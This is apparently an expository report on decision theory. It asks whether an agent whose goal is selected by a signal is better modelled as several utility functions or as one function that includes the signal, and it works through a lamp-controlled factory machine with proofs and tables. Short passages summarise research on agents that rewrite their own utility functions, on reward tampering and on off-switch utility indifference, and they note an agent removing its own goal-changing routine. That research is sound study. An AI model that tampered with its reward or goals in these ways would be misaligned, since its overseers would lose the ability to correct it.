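# One Utility Function or Several Selected by a Signal: When the Two Models of an Agent Predict Different Behaviour

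## Two ways to describe an agent whose goal depends on a signal

Standard models in decision theory give an agent one fixed set of values. Some agents, though, pursue different goals depending on which signal they receive. A theorist can describe such an agent as having several sets of values, with the signal selecting among them, or as having a single set of values in which the signal is one of the things that matter. The two descriptions often predict the same behaviour, and it is not obvious that their predictions ever differ.

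Suppose a factory has a machine with a lamp above it. The machine makes as many paper clips as it can when the lamp is green, and as many staples as it can when the lamp is red. It has enough wire for one batch a day and can produce batch A (10 clips, 0 staples), batch B (0 clips, 4 staples) or batch C (6 clips, 3 staples). It produces A when the lamp is green and B when the lamp is red. Batch C is second best under either colour, so a machine that can detect the lamp's colour never picks C when all three batches are available. The lamp is the *cue*, the external signal on which the agent's goal depends.

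### Utility, lotteries and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. When the lamp is green, the number of clips can serve as the utility, which gives 10 for A, 6 for C and 0 for B. If the machine knows which outcome each option will produce, only the order of these numbers matters. The gaps between them also matter when it chooses among lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with stated probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to orthodox theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

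Suppose the lamp is green and the machine can have either batch C or a coin toss that yields A on heads and B on tails. The toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and C has a utility of 6, so the machine takes C. At a 60 per cent chance of A the machine is indifferent, and above that it gambles. C's utility of 6 therefore means that C lies six tenths of the way up from B to A. Under a red lamp, with staples as the measure, C lies three quarters of the way up from A to B, so the machine gives up C only for a gamble with more than a 75 per cent chance of B.

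In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified measuring preferences this way. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Third, for any worst, middle and best outcome, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. Fourth, if it ranks one lottery at least as high as another, it keeps that ranking when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

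Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves every choice between lotteries unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls this a *positive affine transformation*; other writers say "positive linear". Doubling the green-lamp utilities and adding 3 gives 23 for A, 15 for C and 3 for B. The coin toss is now worth 13, still less than C, and the break-even chance is still 60 per cent. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares this to temperature. If Bristol is at 20°C and Irkutsk at 10°C, Bristol's figure is twice Irkutsk's in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the figures are 68 and 50.

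But the transformation has to cover every outcome. If we double the utility of A alone, the expected utility of the coin toss rises to 10, so the machine now prefers the toss to C. A contributor to the discussion thread *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* traces the puzzle to the same mistake, since someone had rescaled the utilities of vanilla and chocolate ice cream but not the utility of getting neither. The same point distinguishes the two models of the lamp machine.

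### The cue as selector and the cue as part of what matters

Let a world *w* be a complete description of how things turn out, apart from the lamp. In this example, *w* only needs to specify which batch the machine produces. Let *k* be the value of the cue, green or red.

A *switching family* is a set of utility functions over worlds, one for each value of the cue. The machine's family has two members:

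u_green(w) = number of clips in w
u_red(w) = number of staples in w

The machine reads the lamp, selects the matching utility function, and picks the option with the highest expected value of that function. The lamp's state is not an input to either function.

An *extended function* is a single utility function U(w, k) over pairs of a world and a cue value. If r stands for 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green, the machine's extended function could be

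U(w, k) = (1 − r) × clips in w + r × staples in w

This function stays the same when the lamp changes, and only the cue's part of the pair it evaluates is different. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which is about machines with an off-switch, uses the same structure. Each outcome combines the state of the switch with the state of everything else. A compound utility function over these outcomes takes its values from one simple function if nobody has pressed the switch and from another if somebody has.

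Both models produce the same table of numbers.

| Batch | Lamp green | Lamp red |
|---|---|---|
| A (10 clips, 0 staples) | 10 | 0 |
| B (0 clips, 4 staples) | 0 | 4 |
| C (6 clips, 3 staples) | 6 | 3 |

The two descriptions allow different comparisons between the numbers in the table. With the switching family, a reader can compare only numbers in the same column. The 10 for A under green and the 4 for B under red are on separate scales, so they don't show which combination the machine prefers. With the extended function, all the numbers are on one scale, and because 10 is more than 4, the machine prefers a green lamp with batch A to a red lamp with batch B.

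The two descriptions differ in which rescalings leave the agent unchanged. In the switching family, u′_k(w) = a_k × u_k(w) + b_k describes the same agent for any constants b_k and any positive a_k, and these can differ between colours. For the extended function, U′(w, k) = a × U(w, k) + b describes the same agent only if the same a and b apply to both columns. Multiplying the red column by 5, so that B scores 20 and C scores 15, therefore makes no difference to the switching family, but the extended function now describes a different machine, one that would rather have a red lamp and staples than a green lamp and clips.

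Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, writes U(x; φ) when φ causes the agent to have certain preferences over x. He warns readers not to mistake the semicolon for a comma, which would make φ an object of preference too. In his example, a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on age t, according to the formula (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e. The formula contains no preference about age. Its total rises with age if the person has more comfort than excitement, but dividing it by t/100 gives log c + (100/t − 1) log e, which represents the same preferences between c and e at every age, and this total falls with age whenever e is greater than 1.

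Broome was criticising a habit in welfare economics. Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed that when two people's preferences differ, theorists should include the cause of the difference in what is being ranked, after which everyone's preferences would coincide. Broome replies that people who consider a cause of their preferences are still influenced by it. His position as an academic makes him value knowledge, and he prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's, though he knows that as an adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now. This is a strong argument against deriving an extended function from a switching family just by treating the cue as part of what is ranked. The extended function needs comparisons between worlds paired with different cues, and the family does not contain them. The argument leaves open whether some agents do rank pairs of worlds and cues, and an engineer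 could certainly write a program that does.

Broome also allows the same thing to be both a cause of a preference and an object of it. The lamp's actual colour might select the machine's goal, and that goal might include a preference about the lamp's future colour. The colour then has to appear twice in the notation, once as a cause and once as something the machine has preferences about, and merging the two entries repeats the original mistake.

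The switching family is closely related to the economists' idea of a frame. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) study choices that depend on a set of alternatives A and a frame f, which is observable information that affects choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. Their "extended choice function" gives the agent's choice for each pair (A, f). Despite the name, it is not an extended function in the sense above, because it assigns no value to the frame. Dalton and Ghosal (2010) discuss the frame alongside Bernheim and Rangel's "ancillary condition", a feature of the choice environment that plays much the same role. Both notions include the judgement that the signal is irrelevant to a rational assessment, which the switching family does not need. For example, a lamp that shows a machine what the factory requires today is relevant to rationally assessing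 the machine's options.

Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty gives a reason to use the extended function. Savage separated states, which the agent cannot control and may be unsure of, from outcomes, which the agent values. One of his axioms requires the ranking of outcomes to stay the same in every state. If outcomes are simply batches, the lamp machine violates this axiom, because it prefers A to B when the lamp is green and B to A when it is red. Including the lamp's colour in the outcome removes the violation, since "A under green" and "A under red" become two outcomes, each with a fixed value. However, Savage's theory also requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. Some of these now assign "A under green" to a state where the lamp is red, which no machine could bring about.

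Pettigrew's book gives an everyday example of the repair. A person enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. On Monday, they have to decide which flavour a friend should deliver on Friday, and they should clearly choose chocolate. Pettigrew discusses the view that this person values the pleasure of taste all week, and the day only affects which flavour provides it. He accepts this for ice cream. He is more doubtful about Aneri, who expects to value conformity more if she joins the police, because it is hard to name anything she values equally throughout, except perhaps getting whatever she prefers at the time. The lamp machine is somewhere between these cases. We could say that it always values "output that matches the lamp", but we can't tell from that description alone whether this is a real goal or only another way of saying that the lamp switches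 its goals.

### Why ordinary wording does not decide

"If the lamp is red, it wants staples" fits the extended function and switching equally well, though it sounds like a description of switching. This is because English conditionals about wanting have several readings, as the linguist von Fintel shows in *Conditional desires*. For example, "If April lives in Bolivia, she wants to live in Bolivia" reports what April wants in the circumstances where she lives there. Read this way, the sentence about the lamp is true on both models, since a machine under a red lamp goes for staples either way.

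Someone who says "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me" is instead reporting a present desire about a zombie future, and the zombie may well object. On this reading, while its lamp is still green, the machine already wants any red-lamp future to contain staples. An extended function represents this preference directly, but a switching family needs a further rule for judging futures under the other colour.

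Von Fintel finds another reading in a roulette example: if 11 does not come up, Dawn wants an even number. Her desire ranks only the cases in which 11 does not come up. On this reading, the machine ranks red-lamp worlds by their staples, which corresponds to reading down the red column, and it remains open whether the machine would rather have the lamp red or green. An engineer who wrote the sentence into a specification would not have chosen between the two models. The technical term "meta-utility function" is just as ambiguous. In *Meta-utility function*, Yudkowsky uses it for any preference framework composed of several simple utility functions, and one example is an agent whose switch determines what it optimises. Both models of the lamp machine fit this description.

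### What counts as an observable difference

Two models are *observably different* if they predict different choices in some possible situation, or different answers to some question. The definition includes answers because choices don't reveal every preference. Under the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists, preferences are choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, and Rubinstein and Salant, in an essay on revealed preference, also allow preferences about purely hypothetical situations. For example, we can't change the colour of yesterday's lamp, but we can ask the machine whether a different colour would have been better. Answers are weaker evidence than choices, because a machine could print replies unconnected to whatever guides its production.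 An answer therefore bears on the models only if it draws on the same evaluation as the machine's choices.

One program might store a clip-counting routine and a staple-counting routine and load whichever one matches the lamp, while another might evaluate the single formula with r in it. An engineer who opened the casing could tell them apart, but if they give the same output for every input, their observable behaviour is the same. The internal machinery is also an unreliable guide to the right model, since a programmer can compute an extended function with a branch that looks exactly like a switch. The machinery does matter when the machine can rewrite its own program. Arbital argues that an agent may remove a goal-changing routine that its present goal gives it no reason to keep. The machine's choice to remove or keep the routine is then part of its observable behaviour.

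How much the choice between the two models matters depends partly on what a utility function is. Pettigrew distinguishes constructivists, who take preferences as fundamental and derive utilities from them, from realists like himself, who take utilities as fundamental. If the two models gave the agent all the same preferences, a constructivist would regard them as one model in two notations, but a realist could still think that one was true of the agent and the other false. Both would first want to know whether the models ever predict different choices or answers.

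This report examines the claim that the two models can disagree only when the cue is uncertain, when the agent can change it, or when someone asks a counterfactual question about it. In the factory, the machine may have to choose its batch overnight, before the lamp comes on. It may have an arm long enough to reach the lamp's switch. Or an inspector may ask it, after it has made ten clips under a green lamp, whether four staples under a red one would have been better. In all other cases, the lamp's colour is known and fixed, both models compare entries within a single column, and a short proof shows that they must make the same predictions. The claim is hard to defend because "only" requires ruling out every other kind of test.

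## When the two models must predict the same choices

On an ordinary morning, the lamp is already on, and the machine can see the lamp's colour but cannot reach its switch. A switching family and an extended function that describe the same machine predict the same batch on such a morning, so observing more of these mornings would never distinguish them. This result depends on three premises. The *known-cue* premise is that the agent learns the cue's value before it chooses. The *fixed-cue* premise is that none of its options can change that value, either at once or before the outcome arrives. The *same-column* premise is that the agent compares each outcome only with outcomes under the same cue value, so it uses numbers from only one column of the table of utilities.

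None of these follows from the others. The machine may know that the lamp is green and still have an arm that reaches the switch. It may know the colour and have no arm, but still face an inspector who asks whether yesterday would have gone better under red. Both models use the same options and probabilities, and both predict that the agent maximises expected utility, so their predictions can differ only if their utilities differ.

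### The proof

Let u_k be the member of the switching family that the cue value k selects, and let the extended function be

U(w, k) = a_k × u_k(w) + b_k, with every a_k greater than 0.

Suppose the machine knows that the cue is k. An option L leads to worlds w₁, w₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Because L cannot change the cue, each of its outcomes is a pair (w_i, k) with the same k. Write EU(L) for the expected value of U if the machine takes L, and Eu_k(L) for the expected value of u_k. Then

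EU(L) = Σ p_i × [a_k × u_k(w_i) + b_k] = a_k × Eu_k(L) + b_k

The constant b_k comes out whole because the probabilities add up to 1. Any rival option M has an expected value of the same form, with the same a_k and b_k, and subtracting one from the other gives

EU(L) − EU(M) = a_k × [Eu_k(L) − Eu_k(M)]

Since a_k is positive, the two differences have the same sign or are both zero. The extended function therefore ranks L and M exactly as the family does, ties included. The machine has to be certain only of the cue and may be unsure about everything else, such as whether the wire will snap.

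An extended function that agrees with a switching family must have the form a_k × u_k(w) + b_k, because utilities that represent a given set of preferences over lotteries are unique up to a positive affine transformation. If the function ranks every lottery under a red lamp as u_red does, its red column must be a positive multiple of u_red plus a constant, and the same holds for green. Every switching family has extended functions that match it, and the converse also holds. Given any extended function U, we can define u_green(w) as U(w, green) and u_red(w) as U(w, red). These form a switching family with every a_k equal to 1 and every b_k equal to 0, so the proof applies to them.

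The transformation must be affine, not merely increasing. Suppose the red column is the square of the number of staples, which gives 0 for A, 9 for C and 16 for B. The order of the batches is the same as before. But the machine would now give up C for a gamble between B and A once the chance of B passed 9/16, about 56 per cent, whereas the staple-counting machine would require more than 75 per cent. An engineer could detect the difference under a steady red lamp by offering a choice between C and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of B. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a similar case, in which the utilities for different states of the world are increasing but not affine transformations of one another, so the ranking of consequences is the same in every state even though the utilities differ.

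### Three extended functions with the same behaviour

Three extended functions, U1, U2 and U3, all equal the number of clips when the lamp is green. When it is red, U1 equals the number of staples, U2 equals five times that number, and U3 equals that number plus 6.

| Lamp and batch | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, A (10 clips, 0 staples) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Green, C (6 clips, 3 staples) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
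| Green, B (0 clips, 4 staples) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, A (10 clips, 0 staples) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Red, C (6 clips, 3 staples) | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Red, B (0 clips, 4 staples) | 4 | 20 | 10 |

An agent that maximises any of the three functions chooses A under green and B under red. The functions also predict the same choices about gambles. Suppose the lamp is red and the agent must choose between C and a gamble that gives B with probability p and A otherwise. Under U1, the gamble has an expected utility of 4p and C has a utility of 3. The corresponding values are 20p and 15 under U2, and 6 + 4p and 9 under U3. Under all three functions, the gamble and C are equally good when p is 75 per cent.

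The three functions have little in common across the columns. U1 is the machine's original extended function, which favours a green lamp, and U2 is the version with the red column multiplied by 5, which favours a red one. U3 gives each lamp with its best batch a score of 10, so a machine with U3 is indifferent between the two. It also gives a red lamp with batch A, which contains no staples, the same score as a green lamp with six clips. On the extended reading, these are real differences in what the machine values, but they do not affect what it makes on any morning when the three premises hold.

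### Counting what the choices leave open

Suppose an observer has watched the machine choose among every possible lottery under each of n cue values. Each extended function that fits these observations is specified by 2n constants, an a_k and a b_k for each cue value. Two of these are redundant, because multiplying U by a positive number and adding a constant to it does not change the agent. The observations therefore leave 2n − 2 numbers undetermined.

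For the lamp, this makes two. If we set a_green to 1 and b_green to 0, then a_red is the *relative scale*, which sets how much a unit of utility under red counts relative to a unit under green. b_red is the *relative offset*, which raises or lowers every red-lamp world relative to the green-lamp ones. U1 has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, U2 has 5 and 0, and U3 has 1 and 6. Adding an amber light would make it four. The count assumes that the agent cares about something under every cue, since a column of equal numbers represents the same preferences at any scale. It also assumes that the observer sees choices between lotteries. Someone who saw only choices between guaranteed batches would know less and, for example, could not rule out the squared staples.

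Other kinds of choice help, but more data of the same kind does not. *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Inter-Temporal Preferences* (2018) sets out a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 about choices between *acts*, which assign a payoff to each state of the world before the true state is known. If at least three states matter to the agent, and its preferences meet Debreu's conditions, they can be represented by a sum of one function per state, V₁ + V₂ + … + V_n. Another such sum represents the same preferences exactly when each of its terms has the form τ_j + σV_j, where the multiplier σ is the same for every state but the constant τ_j can differ. Choices between acts therefore fix the functions' relative scales but not their offsets, which leaves n − 1 numbers undetermined instead of 2(n − 1). But each V_j still combines the probability of a state with the utility of payoffs in it,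 and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that choices between acts alone cannot separate the two.

The same gap between columns appears in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021). The paper starts from a collection of hypothetical preferences, each conditional on some information about the state. Each preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and so has its own utility function, much as each lamp colour does. To obtain a single state-dependent utility from the collection, the paper adds an axiom called *extended Pareto*, which links the preferences. Roughly, if the agent prefers L to M on learning that the lamp is green, and also on learning that it is red, then it prefers L to M on learning only that the lamp is green or red. The axiom concerns preferences the agent holds before it knows the colour, and a switching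 family contains no such preferences.

### Causal variables and object variables

The semicolon in Broome's U(x; φ) marks the same boundary. He calls x, the things an agent ranks, *object variables* and φ, the things that determine how it ranks them, *causal variables*. His rule for rewriting such a function is that V(x; φ) represents the same preferences, with the same dependence on their causes, if and only if

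V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ), where f is increasing in its first argument.

Because φ is also the second argument of f, the rewriting can differ for each value of the cause. When the lamp is red, one such f multiplies U1 by 5 to give U2, and another adds 6 to give U3. Both leave U1 unchanged when the lamp is green. The three are one set of preferences in three notations if we read them with a semicolon, but three different agents if we read them with a comma. Broome's rule concerns the ranking of alternatives, not gambles between them, so it allows squaring and other changes besides the affine ones in the proof. Where gambles matter, f must take the form a_φ × U + b_φ.

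Because his two formulas for comfort and excitement are related in this way, one total can rise with age while the other falls. A higher value at another age is not evidence that the person would like to be that age. Likewise, U2's value of 20 under red is not, by itself, evidence that the machine would like a red lamp.

Broome shows what goes wrong when we merge a cause of preference with an object of preference. Suppose comfort is addictive, so that the weight a person gives comfort depends on how much comfort they are having now rather than on their age. Someone having 60 units prefers 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to the reverse, and someone having 40 prefers the reverse. Broome uses each of his two formulas to show that we cannot settle which life is better overall by using the same c for the comfort that sets the weight and the comfort being valued. With these quantities and natural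 logarithms, the first formula gives both lives 3.93, while the second gives 6.55 to the life with more comfort and 9.83 to the life with more excitement. The two formulas represented the same preferences before the merger, so at least one of these overall verdicts must be an accident of notation, and Broome thinks both are.

Likewise, we can't infer a preference between lamp colours from a utility function whose columns come only from behaviour under a known lamp colour, because that behaviour fits both models equally well.

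### Three rules for reaching across cues

A switching family contains no comparisons across cues, so a modeller has to add a rule to predict choices with outcomes under more than one cue. Three rules matter for the comparison with extended functions. They have no agreed names in the literature, so the labels here are new.

Under the *present-goal rule*, the agent judges all futures by the function the cue selects now, even those in which the cue will be different. It foresees that its choices in those futures will serve a different function and plans around them. Under the *later-goal rule*, it judges each future by the function the cue will select in that future. Under the *cue-blind rule*, it plans as if the cue will not change.

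Suppose it is Monday, the lamp is green, and the machine knows the lamp will be red on Tuesday whatever happens. The machine has one spare spool of wire besides its daily supply. It can turn the spool into 5 clips today, or keep it until Tuesday, when a better cutter arrives and the spool could make either 6 clips or 3 staples.

| Rule | Using the spool on Monday | Keeping it for Tuesday | Choice |
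|---|---|---|---|
| Present-goal | 5 clips | 0 clips, since Tuesday's machine will make staples | Use it |
| Cue-blind | 5 clips | 6 clips, on the plan that the lamp stays green | Keep it |
| Later-goal | 5 × a_green | 3 × a_red | Depends on a_red ÷ a_green |

The cue-blind machine keeps the spool to make 6 clips, but finds the lamp red on Tuesday and makes 3 staples. The present-goal machine uses up the spool on Monday to make 5 clips. It would do the same even if the spool could yield a thousand staples on Tuesday, because staples have no value to it on Monday. No extended function that adds up the value of the two days can reproduce this. Its a_red must be positive for the machine to make staples under a red lamp, so some number of Tuesday staples would be worth more than 5 Monday clips. Here the machine knows both colours and can change neither, so only the same-column premise fails.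 It is therefore not obvious that uncertainty, influence and counterfactual questions cover every exception.

Several researchers have separately arrived at these rules while studying agents whose goals can change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define three agents that can replace their own utility functions. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates each future step with the function it will have then, which is the later-goal rule. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function and predicts that its current way of choosing will continue, as under the cue-blind rule. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function but predicts that its future self will choose differently, as under the present-goal rule. They add that an agent with an accurate model of its own changes could still maximise the ignorant value. An agent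 that plans by the cue-blind rule may therefore know that the lamp is about to change.

The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) expresses the difference by changing one subscript. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the setting that determines the reward function then. An agent that follows later goals maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times. An agent that follows its present goal maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_now). The paper treats the forecast of later behaviour separately, so the second sum covers both the present-goal rule and the cue-blind rule. Either way, the agent can undo its own work. In the paper's example, it spends time pushing rocks into a goal area, then clears them out to make room for diamonds once its reward function changes.

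In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines a screen that displays the agent's goal and changes from time to time. Her Agent 1 is cue-blind and her Agent 2 follows the later goal. One commenter on the post proposed an agent with the present-goal rule, and another offered a small game that shows the effect of foresight. An agent sends two messages, each either X or Y. At the start it values the sequence XX at 10, XY at −1, YX at 0 and YY at 1. Between the two messages, a program swaps the values of XX and XY. A cue-blind agent sends X, hoping for XX, but then sends Y under its new values and produces the sequence it originally liked least. A present-goal agent foresees that its second message will be Y in any case, so it sends Y first and gets 1 instead of −1 by its original values. Like the cue-blind agent, a later-goal agent sends X and then Y, but it does so deliberately,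 because XY will be worth 10 to it by then.

The present-goal and cue-blind rules sometimes lead to the same behaviour. Economists who study changing tastes call the corresponding procedures "sophisticated" and "naive" choice, where the date plays the role of the cue. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which the two coincide. In one of their examples, a consumer divides an income over three periods, consuming c₁, c₂ and c₃. In the first period, her utility is the fourth root of c₁c₂ plus the square root of c₁c₃. In the second, she uses another function, the simplest version of which is −1/c₂ − 1/c₃.

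With an income of 12 and all prices at 1, the naive consumer spends 6 in the first period and plans to spend about 0.67 in the second and 5.33 in the third. When the second period comes, she spends 3 in each instead. The sophisticated consumer foresees this equal split and still finds it best to spend 6 in the first period. Both therefore spend 6, 3 and 3, as does a consumer who has always maximised the single function c₁ × c₂c₃/(c₂ + c₃). The match holds at all prices and incomes because, in this example, spending in the first period does not depend on later prices. Purchases alone would not reveal the change in tastes, but asking the naive consumer in the first period about her plans would. The premises of the agreement result are therefore sufficient but not necessary. A single function can sometimes match an agent whose goals really do change, even when its choices have consequences on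 both sides of the change.

### Why the later-goal rule becomes an extended function

The later-goal row of the spool table has no definite answer because the switching family doesn't fix the relative scale of its two functions. If the functions are plain counts of clips and staples, 5 clips beat 3 staples and the machine uses the spool on Monday. Dividing clips by 10 and staples by 4 rescales each function to run from 0 to 1 over the three standard batches. The 5 clips are then worth 0.5 and the 3 staples 0.75, so the machine keeps the spool. Both pairs of functions are the same switching family, yet the rule gives opposite results for them. To get a prediction, someone has to decide whether a_red ÷ a_green is above or below 5/3.

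The offsets cancel in the spool problem because each option involves one green day and one red day, which adds b_green + b_red to both sides. They matter when the futures being compared have different lamps. A Tuesday with a green lamp and batch A is worth 10 × a_green + b_green, and a Tuesday with a red lamp and batch B is worth 4 × a_red + b_red. With both scales at 1 and no offsets, as in U1, the green Tuesday is worth 6 more. U3's offset of 6 makes the two Tuesdays equal in value.

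Let w_t be what happens on day t and k_t the lamp's colour that day. A later-goal machine that adds up its days gives a future the value

Σ [a_{k_t} × u_{k_t}(w_t) + b_{k_t}]

Each bracket depends only on a world and a cue value, so it is the extended function U(w, k) from the proof, and the machine maximises the sum of U(w_t, k_t). Once the rule has the numbers it needs, "follow whichever goal will be in force" and "maximise one function that includes the cue" describe the same agent. The exception is a problem where every future being compared has the same later cue. The message game is an example, because the new values will be in force at the end whatever the agent sends first, so the later-goal agent reads all its numbers from one column.

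People can supply the missing numbers without noticing. Broome finds an example in the economist Menahem Yaari's model of addiction. In Broome's simplified version, a drinker's utility in the second period is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the whisky she drinks in each period and b₂ is the bread she eats in the second. Earlier whisky makes her want whisky more, so w₁ is a causal variable. Yaari assumed that a change is good for her if it raises her utility in one period and lowers it in none. With w₂ = 3 and b₂ = 5, raising w₁ from 2 to 4 raises her second-period utility from 11 to 17, apparently an improvement. Dividing the function by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same second-period preferences, but now the same change lowers her utility from 5.5 to 4.25. The apparent improvement came from an arbitrary choice of scale.

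Everitt and colleagues settle the matter by defining every utility function their agents can adopt to take values between 0 and 1, and by having the hedonistic agent add values from different functions as if a point on one equalled a point on another. This convention is harmless for a realistic or ignorant agent, which uses one function at a time, but for the hedonistic agent it fixes every relative scale and offset. A commenter on Heinisch's post expected Agent 2 to favour "big, easy utility functions", which also assumes a common scale, because without one no utility function is bigger than another.

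## Choices made before the cue is known

Suppose the machine has to make its batch in the evening. The next morning, as a van collects the goods, the foreman tosses a fair coin and sets the lamp to green for heads or red for tails. The machine knows the arrangement and has no influence on the coin. The fixed-cue premise still holds, but the known-cue premise fails. The same-column premise fails with it, because every batch now has a possible outcome under each colour. If an extended function takes the colour at delivery as its second argument, U1, U2 and U3 give the batches these expected utilities:

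| Batch | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 clips, 0 staples) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| C (6 clips, 3 staples) | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| B (0 clips, 4 staples) | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Under a steady lamp the three functions always predict the same choice. When the machine must choose before it knows the lamp's colour, U1 and U3 predict A, but U2, with its relative scale of 5, predicts C. U3's relative offset of 6 adds ½ × 6 = 3 to the expected utility of every batch, because the probability of red is ½ whichever batch the machine puts in the van, so the offset doesn't change the ranking. An offset could affect the choice only if the probability of red depended on the batch.

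C is never the best batch once the colour is known, but before the coin lands it can come first as a hedge, because it does fairly well under both colours. To find out when, let q be the chance of red and s the relative scale, with the green scale set to 1. Leaving out the offset, A is worth 10(1 − q), B is worth 4sq, and C is worth 6(1 − q) + 3sq. Dividing all three by 1 − q leaves a single unknown,

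x = s × q/(1 − q)

and the batches score 10, 4x and 6 + 3x. A is best while x is below 4/3, C is best between 4/3 and 6, and B is best above 6. A machine with U1 therefore hedges when the chance of red is between about 57 and 86 per cent, and a machine with U2 hedges between about 21 and 55 per cent.

The machine hedges only if the compromise is good enough, and its hedging does not come from a dislike of risk. C lies 60% of the way from worst to best under green and 75% under red, which add up to more than 100%. A batch of 4 clips and 2 staples would score 40% and 50%, which add up to less than 100%, so no odds or scale would make it the best of the three.

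A switching family needs a further rule to make a prediction here. Under the present-goal rule, a machine whose lamp is green this evening counts clips in every future and makes A, and a machine whose lamp is red makes B. The odds don't affect the choice. Even if the foreman's coin had tails on both sides, so that the morning was certain to be red, the machine with the green lamp would still fill the van with clips. The cue-blind rule leads to the same batches as the present-goal rule. The later-goal rule, once it has a relative scale, leads to the same batches as an extended function such as U1 or U2. If the lamp is dark this evening, the present-goal rule gives no answer.

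We can therefore separate the models by varying the odds and the colour of the lamp this evening. As the chance of red rises from 0 to 1, a machine with an extended function switches from making A to C to B, whatever colour the lamp is this evening. A present-goal machine's choice depends on this evening's colour and not on the odds. Seeing the machine make A once, under a green lamp and with a fair coin, would not separate the models, since U1 also predicts A. We must also fix in advance which colour the extended function takes as its argument. If it took *this evening's* colour, it would compare numbers from only one column and choose the same batches as the present-goal machine.

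### Odds and scale enter as a product

The relative scale and the odds of red appear in x only as a product, so choices cannot separate them. One machine has U2, which weights a staple five times as much as a clip, and a fair coin, so its x is 5 × 1 = 5. A second machine has U1, which weights them equally, and a 5/6 chance of red, so its x is 1 × 5 = 5 as well. The second machine values A, B and C at about 1.67, 3.33 and 3.5, exactly a third of the first machine's 5, 10 and 10.5. The two machines therefore rank all batches, and all lotteries over batches, in the same way.

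The same holds for any number of cue values. Let p_k be the probability that the agent gives to cue value k. If none of its options affects these probabilities, an option L has the expected utility

EU(L) = Σ p_k × a_k × Eu_k(L) + Σ p_k × b_k

The second sum is the same for every option, so it drops out of every comparison. Now replace the probabilities with any other set p′_k, all above zero, and replace each scale with

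a′_k = a_k × p_k/p′_k

Each product p′_k × a′_k equals the old p_k × a_k, so no ranking changes. Bets on the cue therefore reveal only the relative sizes of these products, not the separate values of p_k and a_k.

For some purposes the split does not matter. *Belief identification by proxy*, by the economist Elias Tsakas (2023), accepts that all the ways of splitting the products predict the same choices between the same bets. An earlier version, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some theorists therefore see no real problem, but replies that people often want to know an agent's beliefs for reasons other than predicting the agent's choices. For example, an investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to guide her own purchases rather than to predict his.

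The split also affects predictions once the agent's beliefs change. Suppose the two machines have identical records until an engineer tells them that the coin is fair, and both believe it. The machine with U2 already believed this, so it keeps making C. The machine with U1 had put the chance of red at 5/6, so it switches to A.

Looking for a cue that seems neutral does not help. Baccelli describes a bettor who always finds receiving x if some event happens and y if it does not exactly as good as the reverse. This indifference fits a probability of one half if prizes are worth the same whether or not the event happens, but it fits a probability of one third equally well if every prize is worth twice as much to the bettor when the event happens. Some theorists, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, start from an "ethically neutral" event, one whose occurrence the agent does not care about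 in itself. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, because bets cannot show that an event is neutral in the required sense.

### How economists met the problem

Savage's theory infers a person's beliefs from their bets by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state of the world. When that assumption fails, economists call the person's utility *state-dependent*. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published as Aumann, 1987). *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) retells its main example. A man loves his wife, who needs a routine but dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, he may prefer to bet on her survival,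 because money won after her death would be "somehow worthless" to him. An observer who assumed that $100 is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies would wrongly conclude that he thinks her chance of survival is better than even.

Savage agreed that the problem was serious. According to Tsakas, Savage wrote back that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

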